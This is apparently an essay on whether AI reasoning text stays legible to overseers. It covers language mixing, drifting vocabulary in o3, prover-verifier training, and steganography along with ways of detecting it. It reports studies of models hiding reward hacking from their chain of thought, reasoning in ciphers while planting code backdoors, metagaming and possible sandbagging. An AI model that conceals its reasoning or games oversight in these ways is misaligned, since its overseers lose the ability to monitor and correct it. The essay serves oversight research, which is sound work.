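The need for such tests depends on which language a model reasons in, and for most users that language isn't their own. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models logic puzzles in six languages and identified the language of each line of reasoning. The models mostly kept to the puzzle's language when it was English or Chinese, but often drifted into one of those two when it was Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese. One model working on Arabic puzzles used Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. Mixing increased as the puzzles got harder, but the final answers were usually in the user's language.

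Wang and colleagues attribute this to how developers train the models. If the score in reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) depends only on the final answer, the model can reason in whichever language works best. To support this explanation, they restricted models to writing in one script. Making models reason about Hindi puzzles in Latin letters raised accuracy by at least 44%, and in the best case more than doubled it, while Hindi's own script gave the worst results. Models did best in Latin letters on English and French puzzles, and in Chinese characters on Chinese ones.

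DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made DeepSeek-R1, tried to stop the mixing during training by adding a language-consistency reward, the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. A model that reasons about a French question in 80 French words and 20 English ones would get 0.8 for consistency, on top of its score for a correct answer. DeepSeek reported that this made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but kept the reward because people found the result easier to read. The reward reduced mixing, but Wang and colleagues still found mixed reasoning in the finished model, particularly on French puzzles.

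Researchers do not all agree that mixing languages helps. Wang and colleagues cite another group's finding that unmixed responses to logic puzzles were more often correct. That could be true even if mixing does no harm, since models mix more on hard puzzles and also get more of them wrong. The experiment with blocked scripts is better evidence because the researchers, not the model, chose the script.

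A model that drafts a Georgian contract from an English brief will often reason in English, which is convenient for an English-speaking overseer. A purchasing manager who can't read Georgian might still be able to read the model's reasons for writing clause 14. A Greek user who can't read English would be able to read the same model's answer in Greek, but not its reasoning in English.

### What the choice costs

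Developers can make a model reason in the user's language, but the resulting loss of accuracy varies greatly. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the same 500 problems, as reported by Barua and colleagues. The first column of figures reflects only how well the model reads the language of the problem, and the second also includes the loss from reasoning in that language.

| Language of the problem | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in that language |
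|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Japanese | 93.2% | 77.6% |
| Thai | 91.6% | 77.4% |
| Afrikaans | 93.4% | 76.8% |
| Chinese | 96.0% | 70.6% |
| Latvian | 93.6% | 70.0% |
| Marathi | 89.8% | 45.6% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% |

The model scores about 4 points lower when it reads the problem in Telugu instead of English, and another 60 points lower when it also has to reason in Telugu. A model can therefore read a language well enough to be useful even if it reasons badly in it. This makes it much more helpful to an overseer who needs Telugu read for them than to a Telugu speaker who wants to follow the model's reasoning directly in Telugu.

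Part of this loss comes from a lack of training in other languages. The researchers had taught Qwen3-8B to reason from 20,000 examples, all in English. Two projects from 2026 supplied the missing training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on about 118,000 mostly Greek examples, half of them with written-out reasoning. Before training, none of 1,000 chains of thought was in Greek, even when the question was. Afterward, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. The best of fifteen trained versions scored 76.5% on a Greek test, compared with 77.2% for the original model.

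The test was too noisy to confirm the apparent finding that reasoning in Greek barely lowers the score. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one training run, changing only the random seed, the score moved by as much as 7.7 points. They estimate that detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 runs of each version, which they couldn't afford. Reasoning in Greek could easily lower the score by a few points without the test detecting it. Greek also needs more than twice as many tokens per word as English, so the same reasoning takes longer to write and costs more, although one of the trained models made up for this by reasoning more briefly.

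Lim, Tjhi and Chieu (2026), in *Native Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Low-Resource Southeast Asian Languages*, found a clearer loss. They trained models to reason in Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, along with English and Chinese, and tested them on problems from a hard mathematics competition. Their main score counts a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning was in the wrong language. On this score, an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 17.8% to 47.5%, mostly because it used the right language more often. On correct answers alone, the same model fell from 68.6% to 60.9%. These figures are averages over all seven languages, so if English and Chinese lost nothing, the other five lost about 11 points on average. A smaller model lost no accuracy, but it reasoned in the requested language only about 60% of the time.

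A Greek user can follow reasoning in Greek, but an English-speaking safety team may have to translate it. After the Greek training, the model thought in English less than half the time when asked, and further training raised that rate by only about 9 percentage points.

The alternative is to let the model reason in whatever language suits it and translate the text afterwards. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but the overseer can't check the translation against the original. Long reasoning also seems hard to translate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that a model asked to translate a chain of thought tends to return a tidy summary, so they had models solve each problem again in Greek instead. Lim and colleagues did train on translations, and in a trial with Chinese, English and Indonesian, their 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 69.6% to 36.9% when a translator model translated in a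 single pass. When software checked each translation and retried up to ten times, the score rose to 62.7%. Summaries are a particular problem for an overseer because they leave out false starts and abandoned plans, which may be what the overseer most needs to see.

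## Reasoning text that has drifted from ordinary language

A model's chain of thought can drift into usages found only in that model's reasoning. The words may still be English, but no dictionary gives the meanings they have there. A manager who can't read Georgian can hire someone who does, but there may be nobody to hire who can read this kind of reasoning.

### Why training can change the words

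A language model first learns to write from text that people wrote, so at that stage it uses words much as people do. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, the training on final answers alone that can lead a model to mix languages, can also loosen words from their usual meanings. Let *p*(*z*) be the probability that the model writes a particular chain of thought *z*, and *a*(*z*) the probability that its answer is right after writing it. Training tries to raise the average score:

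average score = sum of *p*(*z*) × *a*(*z*), over all possible *z*

This formula does not depend on whether anyone can read *z*. Suppose the model answers equally well after writing "the graders will check this" and "the watchers will check this". Shifting probability from the first sentence to the second leaves the score unchanged, so training does nothing to reverse the shift.

Reasoning text can begin to drift from ordinary language by chance. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time whatever it writes, two attempts containing an odd word will both succeed 36% of the time. Training makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including a word that contributed nothing. Failures can likewise make the word rarer by chance, so the vocabulary changes at random. Meta's developers saw gibberish become rarer early in the training of a coding model, because it usually led to lower scores,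 and then sometimes become more common again after it had appeared in successful attempts. Words can also change because the new ones are useful. For example, many developers penalise long reasoning, which favours abbreviations.

Developers can penalize a model during training for straying from the way it wrote at the start. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a small penalty of this kind when they trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics. The model's answers were right, but its solutions still became largely unintelligible. The penalty measures how likely the original model would have been to write the same words, but doesn't measure whether their meaning has changed.

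Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. The contractors judged solutions from before the training reliably, but were slower and less accurate with later ones. The model had also started to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer, so some of the contractors' difficulty may have come from lack of time. Giving a second group ten minutes per solution would have shown how much of the difficulty this explained.

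### The vocabulary of o3

The best-known case of strange reasoning text comes from o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. Schoen and colleagues (2025) tested o3 for deceptive behaviour and found that it used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as the word appears in ordinary web text. The model also used "disclaim", "illusions" and "vantage" unusually often, sometimes in repetitive strings with no apparent grammar.

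OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) later tracked the vocabulary across versions of the model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Metagaming means reasoning about how somebody outside the story of a task might score or monitor the model. For instance, in one test's story the model must report to a safety board, and the model wonders whether a hidden evaluation will compare its answers. The model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early in training. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to whoever or whatever was assessing it from outside the story.

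Words like "watchers" are harder for an overseer to deal with than "disclaim" and "illusions". Anybody who reads "disclaim disclaim illusions" knows they haven't understood it, but in a story about a safety board, a reader could easily take "watchers" for people in the story. That would be false parsing, like the investigators' mistake over the agent named PHASEONE. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find the words whose meaning had changed.

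Some words seem to have taken on a broader meaning rather than a different one. The evaluator METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed its tests to Redwood Research when another organisation was running them. This may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. In five tests of deceptive behaviour, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

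Researchers know less about what the odd words do for the model. The repetitive strings probably do little. Schoen has since reported that they were much rarer in versions of o3 from before safety training, which suggests that safety training produced most of them, rather than the pursuit of right answers. The model does use "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to things it reasons about. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell directly from the chain of thought why the model misbehaved in tests. A glossary of o3's terms would therefore help an overseer but would not explain everything.

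### Fourteen models, and one of them again

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined the reasoning of 14 models, using GPT-4o to score each chain of thought for illegibility. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then wrote coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more readable. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less readable reasoning. Reasoning also became less readable on harder questions.

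Jose also tested whether the models were using the unreadable text. He cut off chains of thought where they passed a threshold of illegibility and made the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. That suggests the unreadable part was contributing, but the cut also removes any readable steps that came later, and unfinished reasoning is less useful whether or not it is readable. The drop is best compared with the drop from cutting off readable chains of thought at the same length.

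The result for R1 depended heavily on which company hosted the model. DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to run, and Jose had sent his questions to a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist thought the paper's examples looked like the output of a badly configured server, and reran Jose's code with a different host, Novita. Both runs used 100 graduate-level science questions with the multiple-choice options removed, three attempts at each question, and the same grader. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts stored the model's numbers at the same reduced precision.

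| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Attempts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With about 300 attempts per host, the 4-point difference in correct answers could easily be chance, but the 11.5-point difference in incorrect answers probably isn't. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least readable, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Some of that gap was expected, since nostalgebraist picked those questions because Targon's run had gone badly on them. The overall figures still make it hard to argue that Targon was running the better version of R1, or that R1 needed gibberish to produce good answers.

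Jose found this convincing and agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. But he thought the results for Alibaba's models were probably less sensitive to the host, though he wasn't confident. He also pointed out that unreadable reasoning can help a model even if readable reasoning would have helped it more. In another of his experiments, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, readable chains of thought were not noticeably more accurate overall, although readability was associated with better answers on some questions and worse answers on others. nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun hadn't tested whether the gibberish was better than no reasoning.

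They also discussed what the score measures. Jose had heard from other readers that GPT-4o gave high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. In the rerun, for example, the grader gave the three worst texts a 5, citing chemical notation, convoluted naming and repetition, but a chemist might have had no trouble with the notation. The score therefore doesn't distinguish between a reader who lacks a decoder and one who lacks the skill to follow the text, and neither does the legibility scale of Emmons and colleagues. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes limits to what model judges can detect, and the difficulty of reproducing OpenAI-style illegibility in open models.

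A readability score can also understate how hard a text is to understand. If a fluent sentence uses "watchers" in an unusual sense, a grader that assumes the usual sense should still give it a good score, despite having misread it.

### Whether a weaker model can use the text

Researchers can test a text's legibility by measuring what a reader can do with it instead of asking how clear it looks. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models incomplete chains of thought from stronger ones and measured how well the small models finished the problems. This measure, which they call transfer utility, resembles usable information because it depends on what a particular class of readers can get out of a text. They used about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models, on mathematics, law-school admission questions and graduate-level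 science.

The most accurate models didn't write the most useful reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked eleventh of the twelve models for transfer utility, while QwQ ranked highly with an accuracy of 51%. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Longer reasoning was generally more helpful, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between length and transfer utility.

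Roytburg and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning as condensed. If a chain of thought skips steps that a small model can't fill in, the small model will fail even when every word has its dictionary meaning. Plainer wording wouldn't help it much, but writing out the missing steps would. A low score from the small model is therefore weak evidence that the larger model's language has drifted.

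They also tested whether the measure predicts anything about oversight. A larger model inserted a wrong answer partway through a chain of thought and carried it through to the conclusion with as few edits as possible. A small monitor, Phi-3-Mini, then judged whether the reasoning was correct. On mathematics, the monitor's precision (the share of flagged texts that were wrong) rose with the transfer utility of the model that wrote the reasoning. The rank correlation was 0.90, and 0.84 after allowing for length. For mistakes the models had made themselves, it was 0.87, but only 0.48 after allowing for length.

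On the law-school questions, the monitor raised fewer false alarms when the reasoning was more useful, but it didn't catch more errors. On graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Their explanation is that checking such reasoning takes facts that small models don't know and can't derive from the text. Clearer writing does little to supply those facts. The researchers warn that these are only correlations and that a dozen models is a small sample. They didn't test human readers.

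The small monitor judged R1's mathematical reasoning about as accurately as any other model's, which would be surprising if R1 usually wrote gibberish. But the questions in Jose's study were harder for R1, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### What strange text might be

A passage that makes no sense to an overseer could be useful shorthand, a habit left over from training, the result of a fault in the server running the model, or an attempt to hide something. The right response depends on which it is. The overseer needs a glossary to read shorthand, and a faulty server needs repair. Ignoring a leftover habit is fine, but ignoring an attempt to hide a plan could be disastrous.

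Some experiments would help to separate the possible explanations for the strange text. Researchers could run the same model on another server, or replace the strange words with meaningless filler of the same length and let the model continue from there. They could also compare how often strange text appears in different kinds of task.

| Explanation | On another server | After replacing the words with filler | Where it is most common |
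|---|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | Stays | Accuracy falls | Where the shorthand saves effort |
| Leftover habit | Stays | Accuracy holds | Anywhere, including easy tasks |
| Server fault | Disappears | Accuracy holds or improves | With particular hosts |
| Concealment | Stays | The hidden plan may fail | Where the model has something to hide |

Only the first experiment, which accounted for most of R1's gibberish, gives a fairly clean result. The results of replacing words are harder to interpret because a model accustomed to its own odd phrases may do worse without them even if they carry no content. Jose thinks something like this happens, in that the strange words don't state any steps of the argument but the model still does useful computation internally while it writes them. An overseer could then decode every word and learn nothing. It would help to run a fourth experiment that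 rewrites the passage in plain English and lets the model continue from there. If the model then does as well as before, and clearly better than with filler, the rewrite has probably captured content that the model was using.

The third experiment counts against concealment as the main explanation for o3's odd words. They were more common on science questions than in tests for deceptive behaviour, where the model had more reason to hide something. Disguise also requires a model to control how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats the lack of such control as reassuring, but this may not apply to every company's models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini models generally have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that nobody knew how much Gemini 3.1 Pro had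 when it came out, because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. A model that wanted to hide a message would in any case do better to put it in normal-looking text.

Researchers disagree about how common drift would be if developers did nothing to prevent it. Schoen expects that outcome-based training will by default change what words mean. nostalgebraist thinks readability depends on messy details of each training run, and regards o3 as an outlier because other companies' models, some more capable, write reasoning much closer to ordinary English. Schoen replies that those companies may have trained their models to reason readably without disclosing it. Anthropic, for example, accidentally let graders see the reasoning during part of the training of several Claude models, so Claude's readable reasoning can't show what happens without such pressure. That point is fair, but so is nostalgebraist's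 answer that if undisclosed training can explain every readable model, no finished model could count as evidence against Schoen's view. A developer could settle much of this by training two copies of one model, with pressure for readable reasoning on only one, and publishing samples from throughout both runs.

### Training models to write for a checker

Kirchner and colleagues showed that training a model for right answers can make its solutions unreadable, and they tried to prevent this by having the model write for a weaker reader. Their method, prover–verifier training, uses a large model as the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one as the verifier, which scores how convincing they are. Each round of training has two stages.

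1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from provers in earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to write convincing solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a high score for a solution that is convincing and correct. In the "sneaky" role it earns one for a solution that is convincing and wrong.

The sneaky solutions then help train the next verifier, which has to learn to reject them. The training aims for completeness, meaning that the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, meaning that no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Real models achieve neither perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for improvement over the rounds.

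When the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution. The helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors working under time limits judged its solutions faster and more accurately, even though its training had involved no human readers. By the end, its solutions were as readable as those from before training and much more often correct, though less often correct than those of the prover trained only for right answers. This loss of accuracy is sometimes called a legibility tax.

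When the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were unreadable. When the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. This may be because a large verifier can follow text that people can't, so training would not push the prover to write readably for them. Kirchner and colleagues say that poor settings could also explain both failures.

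The method needs problems with known answers, which are easy to get for school mathematics but hard to get for most of what an overseer has to judge. It also improves legibility only in the sense that a reader can check whether a solution is right, regardless of how the prover arrived at it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the legibility tax by letting the model reason however it likes and then write a separate proof for the reader. That would suit someone who only wants to know whether an answer is correct, but not an overseer who is reading the reasoning to find out what the model is planning.

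Later work has added to the case for training readability directly. Roytburg and colleagues found almost no relation between transfer utility and the scores of three reward models, which developers use as judges in training. Training on those scores would thus give a model little incentive to write reasoning that weaker readers can use. They suggest using transfer utility as an extra objective and as a check on cheating in prover–verifier training. Nobody has yet shown that raising transfer utility makes a model easier to monitor.

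### Readable text that leaves out the shortcut

Pressure on a model's reasoning can also remove what an overseer needs to see while leaving the text readable. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model can learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving when its chain of thought is under strong direct supervision. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a later example at Google, in which a training penalty for reward hacking mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

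Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Over the course of training, terms connected with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Somebody counting those terms would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. Features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

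If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, roughly quadrupling in number and tripling as a share of the total. Those that were mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. A perfect monitor that read only the reasoning could have caught 89% of shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

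In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from the grader's view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it covers only two runs.

This failure is different from o3's vocabulary. On the two scales of Emmons and colleagues, such reasoning could score 4 for legibility while its coverage fell, because the words are clear but part of the reasoning is missing. A translator or a glossary can't restore a sentence that the model never wrote. In the contract example, the manager would receive a perfect English translation of a draft from which somebody had removed clause 14. The manager would fail at the first step, getting access to the material, and would probably not know it. Google could detect the change because it also examined the solutions.

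Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not always be enough to prevent this. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways training on outputs alone can affect the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also rewards that reasoning. Google's comparison run showed no obvious effect of this kind on how often the model mentioned hacking.

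Sometimes even the developer can't tell whether reasoning has improved or become less complete. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a motive to falsify a log of measurements. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, the share of attempts that contained metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have stopped thinking about who was checking, or it may have kept doing so without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to distinguish the two.

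## Hidden messages in ordinary-looking text

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in text that reads as normal, so that only the intended readers suspect it is there. It differs from encryption, which conceals the content of a message but not its existence. As in other cases of false parsing, the overseer has no reason to ask for help because the text seems normal.

### The prisoners and the warden

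Anderson, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, traces the open scientific study of hidden messages to a problem that the cryptographer Gus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. All their letters go through the warden, who will put both prisoners in solitary confinement if any letter seems to be in code, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

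Simmons's actual interest was arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, how many missiles were there but not where they were. Each side had to determine whether the other's equipment could secretly send the forbidden information along with the permitted reports.

When the overseen system is an AI model, the monitor is the warden. The prisoners could be two models working together. A single model can also fill both prisoners' roles if it writes a chain of thought and then reads it back to decide what to do next.

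Anderson distinguishes passive wardens, who read messages and either pass or stop them, from active ones, who alter messages to destroy anything hidden in them. American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient's reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the exact word had mattered.

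### When no test on the text can work

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the passive warden's job as a statistical problem. Let *P*₀(*x*) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the text *x*, and *P*₁(*x*) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. The relative entropy measures how far apart these two distributions are:

*D* = sum of *P*₀(*x*) × log₂(*P*₀(*x*) / *P*₁(*x*)), over all *x*

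The smaller *D* is, the safer the prisoners are. Cachin showed that a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a fraction 2^(−*D*) of the hidden messages. This minimum is 12.5% if *D* is 3 bits and 93% if *D* is 0.1 bits. Reading more letters helps the warden. If the prisoners send 50 independent letters, each with a *D* of 0.1 bits, and hide something in all of them or none, the total *D* is 5 bits and the minimum falls to 3%.

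*D* is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and then more letters don't help the warden. Any test on the text sorts letters into suspicious and acceptable. Suppose a test flags 30% of the letters with hidden messages. Each possible text is just as common among innocent letters, so the test flags 30% of those too. If half of all letters are innocent, the test is right about 30% of one half and 70% of the other, or 50% overall, which the warden could match by tossing a coin. The overall accuracy is 50% whatever percentage the test flags.

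The manager with two Georgian drafts was in a similar position, but only because they couldn't read Georgian. Here, even a reader with unlimited skill and computing power would do no better. But the proof covers only tests on the text alone. A warden who finds the prisoners' codebook, or who watches what they do after reading a letter, has more evidence.

### No trusted sample of innocent reasoning

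Cachin warned that the definition is only as good as one's model of innocent text. A well-encrypted message looks like random digits. Under a model in which innocent prisoners usually send each other random digits, it would count as perfectly hidden, but no real warden would let it through.

Nobody has an accurate model of what a chain of thought looks like when it has no hidden content. Anwar and colleagues point out that to collect a sample of such reasoning, an overseer would already have to know that none of it contained hidden content, which is what the sample was meant to help detect. A sample from another model may not help, because models reason in different styles and training can change a model's wording for harmless reasons, as may have happened with o3.

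A model that grades reasoning for legibility, as GPT-4o did in Jose's study, also compares it with some standard of normal reasoning, so it can miss a well-hidden message.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues proposed judging a text by what readers can do with it instead of how it looks. A prisoner who has received an escape plan is more likely to escape. Likewise, a hidden message should help a reader who knows the code (the receiver) more than an equally able reader who doesn't (the sentinel, whom the overseer trusts). The comparison has four steps.

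1. Choose a task with known answers that the suspected hidden content would help with.
2. Have both readers try the task without the text.
3. Have both try it again with the text, under the same instructions.
4. Subtract the sentinel's improvement from the receiver's. The difference is the steganographic gap.

When an overseer suspects a single model of hiding its reasoning, the model itself is the receiver of any hidden message. Researchers give the model its own reasoning back and make it answer immediately, so that it can't solve the problem again from scratch.

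In the contract example, the text improved accuracy by 40 points for someone who reads Georgian and by 10 points for someone with a phrasebook. If the first person is the receiver and the second is the sentinel, the gap is 30 points. Dividing this by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 30/40, or 0.75, which means the sentinel misses three quarters of the receiver's gain. A normalised gap of 0 means that both gain equally, and 1 means that the sentinel gains nothing.

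The gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, not on how much of it there is. One hidden bit can produce a large gap if a decision depends on it, while a long hidden serial number unrelated to the task produces none.

The Georgian contract produced a gap even though nobody had used a code in it. A gap therefore shows that one reader can use something the other can't, but not that anyone meant to conceal it.

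### Testing the gap on planted codes

Current models are poor at steganographic reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had planted. Their coin-flip experiment used three models, one trained with no code words, one with two (Sun and Moon) and one with four. Each model then served as receiver and as sentinel.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
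|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four code words | None | 52 points | about 4 points | 0.92 |
| Four code words | Two | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Two code words | None | 50 points | about 15 points | 0.70 |
| None | None | 35 points | 34 points | 0.01 |

The sentinel is missing two of the receiver's code words in both the second and third rows, but the gap is more than twice as large in the third. Counting missing code words is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the sentinel can do.

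In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while solving programming problems with code that contained a backdoor, a flaw that a secret input triggers. The readers had to recover the secret input from the reasoning. The gap widened as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may be able to partly decode each other's ciphers, or that GPT-5's stricter guardrails interfered. If the first explanation is right, an overseer from the suspect model's family might do better than a more capable model from outside it.

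The gap should disappear when any capable reader can pick up the message. To check this, the researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide them from the summaries alone. It learned to convey the decision through the tone of the summary. Using these summaries, the trained model and the original model each got about 88% of the decisions right. The gap was negative because the original model started from a lower score and so gained more.

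### Where the comparison goes wrong

The gap is misleading if the sentinel is simply less able than the receiver. Suppose a text contains a measurement that points to the right answer 69% of the time. A receiver who can interpret the measurement is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel who always answers yes is right 50%. The normalised gap is 1, even though nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels of different abilities, because a gap that persists with very capable sentinels is better evidence of a code.

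Even a capable sentinel may need help to perform as well as it can. In another loan experiment, an unfamiliar style of summary led a sentinel to approve applications regardless of the finances, and it was right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 65% when the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style. Without that step, they would have overestimated the gap.

A well-matched sentinel will be hardest to find for the most capable models. Another copy of the same model is the closest match in ability, but it would know any code the original learned in training. An older model is less likely to know the code, but is also likely to be less capable.

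The choice of task matters as much. Anwar and colleagues proved that no finite list of tasks can detect every hidden message. Adding tasks can only narrow the range of messages that go undetected. A message may also be useless during the test and become useful later, when the receiver learns another fact or meets a situation that the test didn't include. The method also assumes that the overseer can replay the text to both readers in a safe environment and see its effect soon afterwards.

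A deceptive receiver could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be harder here than on an ordinary test. A receiver that ignored its own reasoning altogether would be easy to notice, so it would have to try to match the sentinel's performance, and the overseer can keep the sentinel's identity secret. The argument is plausible, but they leave it to future work to develop estimates that withstand sandbagging.

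### Paraphrasing as a test

An overseer can also change the wording, as the wartime censor did. If a model's success depends on something hidden in its exact words, the model should do worse when its text is paraphrased without changing the meaning.

Anthropic has used paraphrasing to test whether a model's reasoning contains hidden content that improves its performance. Its researchers collect reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning and have another model paraphrase it. They then train two copies of the model from before reinforcement learning, one to imitate the original reasoning and the other to imitate the paraphrases, and compare their scores. With an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two copies did almost equally well on mathematics problems, which suggests that hidden content wasn't contributing much.

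This conclusion holds only if the paraphrase removed any code. Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing does so by planting six signals in summaries of loan applications, two each in the layout, the wording and the meaning. Each signal revealed the applicant's nationality, which in this artificial setting determined the right decision. Readers trained on the signals were always right before paraphrasing. The table shows how often they were right afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing.

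| Location of the signals | After a gentle paraphrase | After an aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

The gentle paraphrase, adapted from Anthropic's, removed only one of the six signals. The aggressive paraphrase disrupted the signals in layout and wording much more, but damaged the content of 16% of the summaries. In one, yearly expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses. Neither paraphrase disrupted the signals carried by the meaning much, and a perfectly faithful paraphrase would leave them intact because it has to preserve the meaning.

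Either result of the paraphrasing test is ambiguous. If performance holds up, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived. If performance falls, the paraphrase may have removed a code or just garbled the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their signals were neater than any that might arise in training. A paraphrase might destroy those messier signals more easily, so the experiment shows that the test can fail but not how often it would.

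The steganographic gap was positive for all six signals, ranging from 27 to 52 points. The comparison favoured this measure because the researchers had planted the signals and knew which task would expose them.

Paraphrasing can also make a code readable instead of destroying it. In the coin experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the reasoning to shrink the gap between how much it helped the receiver and how much it helped the sentinel. They penalized the model for changing the receiver's answer. The rewritten text helped the sentinel more and the receiver about as much as before, which nearly eliminated the gap.

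### What present models can do

To work out a problem in hidden text, rather than just hide a finished message, a model has to write each intermediate result into an innocent-looking answer and use it in the next step. This matters for monitoring because some plans are too complicated for a model to carry out without writing its reasoning down. If that reasoning is absent from the chain of thought, an overseer can infer that the model isn't pursuing such a plan, but only if the model can't reason in hidden text.

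*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 34 models on hiding a given sequence of numbers in an answer to an unrelated question. Claude Opus 4.5 got 92% of the numbers right when the sequence had four digits, but 12% when it had 50. A monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't detect the hidden sequences. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, so the ability seems to be growing.

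Five newer models then had to solve problems by reasoning in hidden text. Karpov chose problems that they could usually solve with open reasoning but not without it. He counted a success only if the monitor noticed nothing and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it wrote 400 full stops first. The success rate was usually zero and never exceeded 11% for any model and type of problem. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems after writing full stops but not with hidden reasoning, and the reverse never happened. Some models refused to hide anything or ignored the instruction, so these results may understate what they are able to do.

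In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) trained models to hide messages and reasoning, as well as instructing them to do so. Models readily learned to hide messages they were given. On most tasks, they learned hidden reasoning only when trained directly on worked examples, and this took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as learning to hide messages. Several models never learned hidden reasoning on some tasks.

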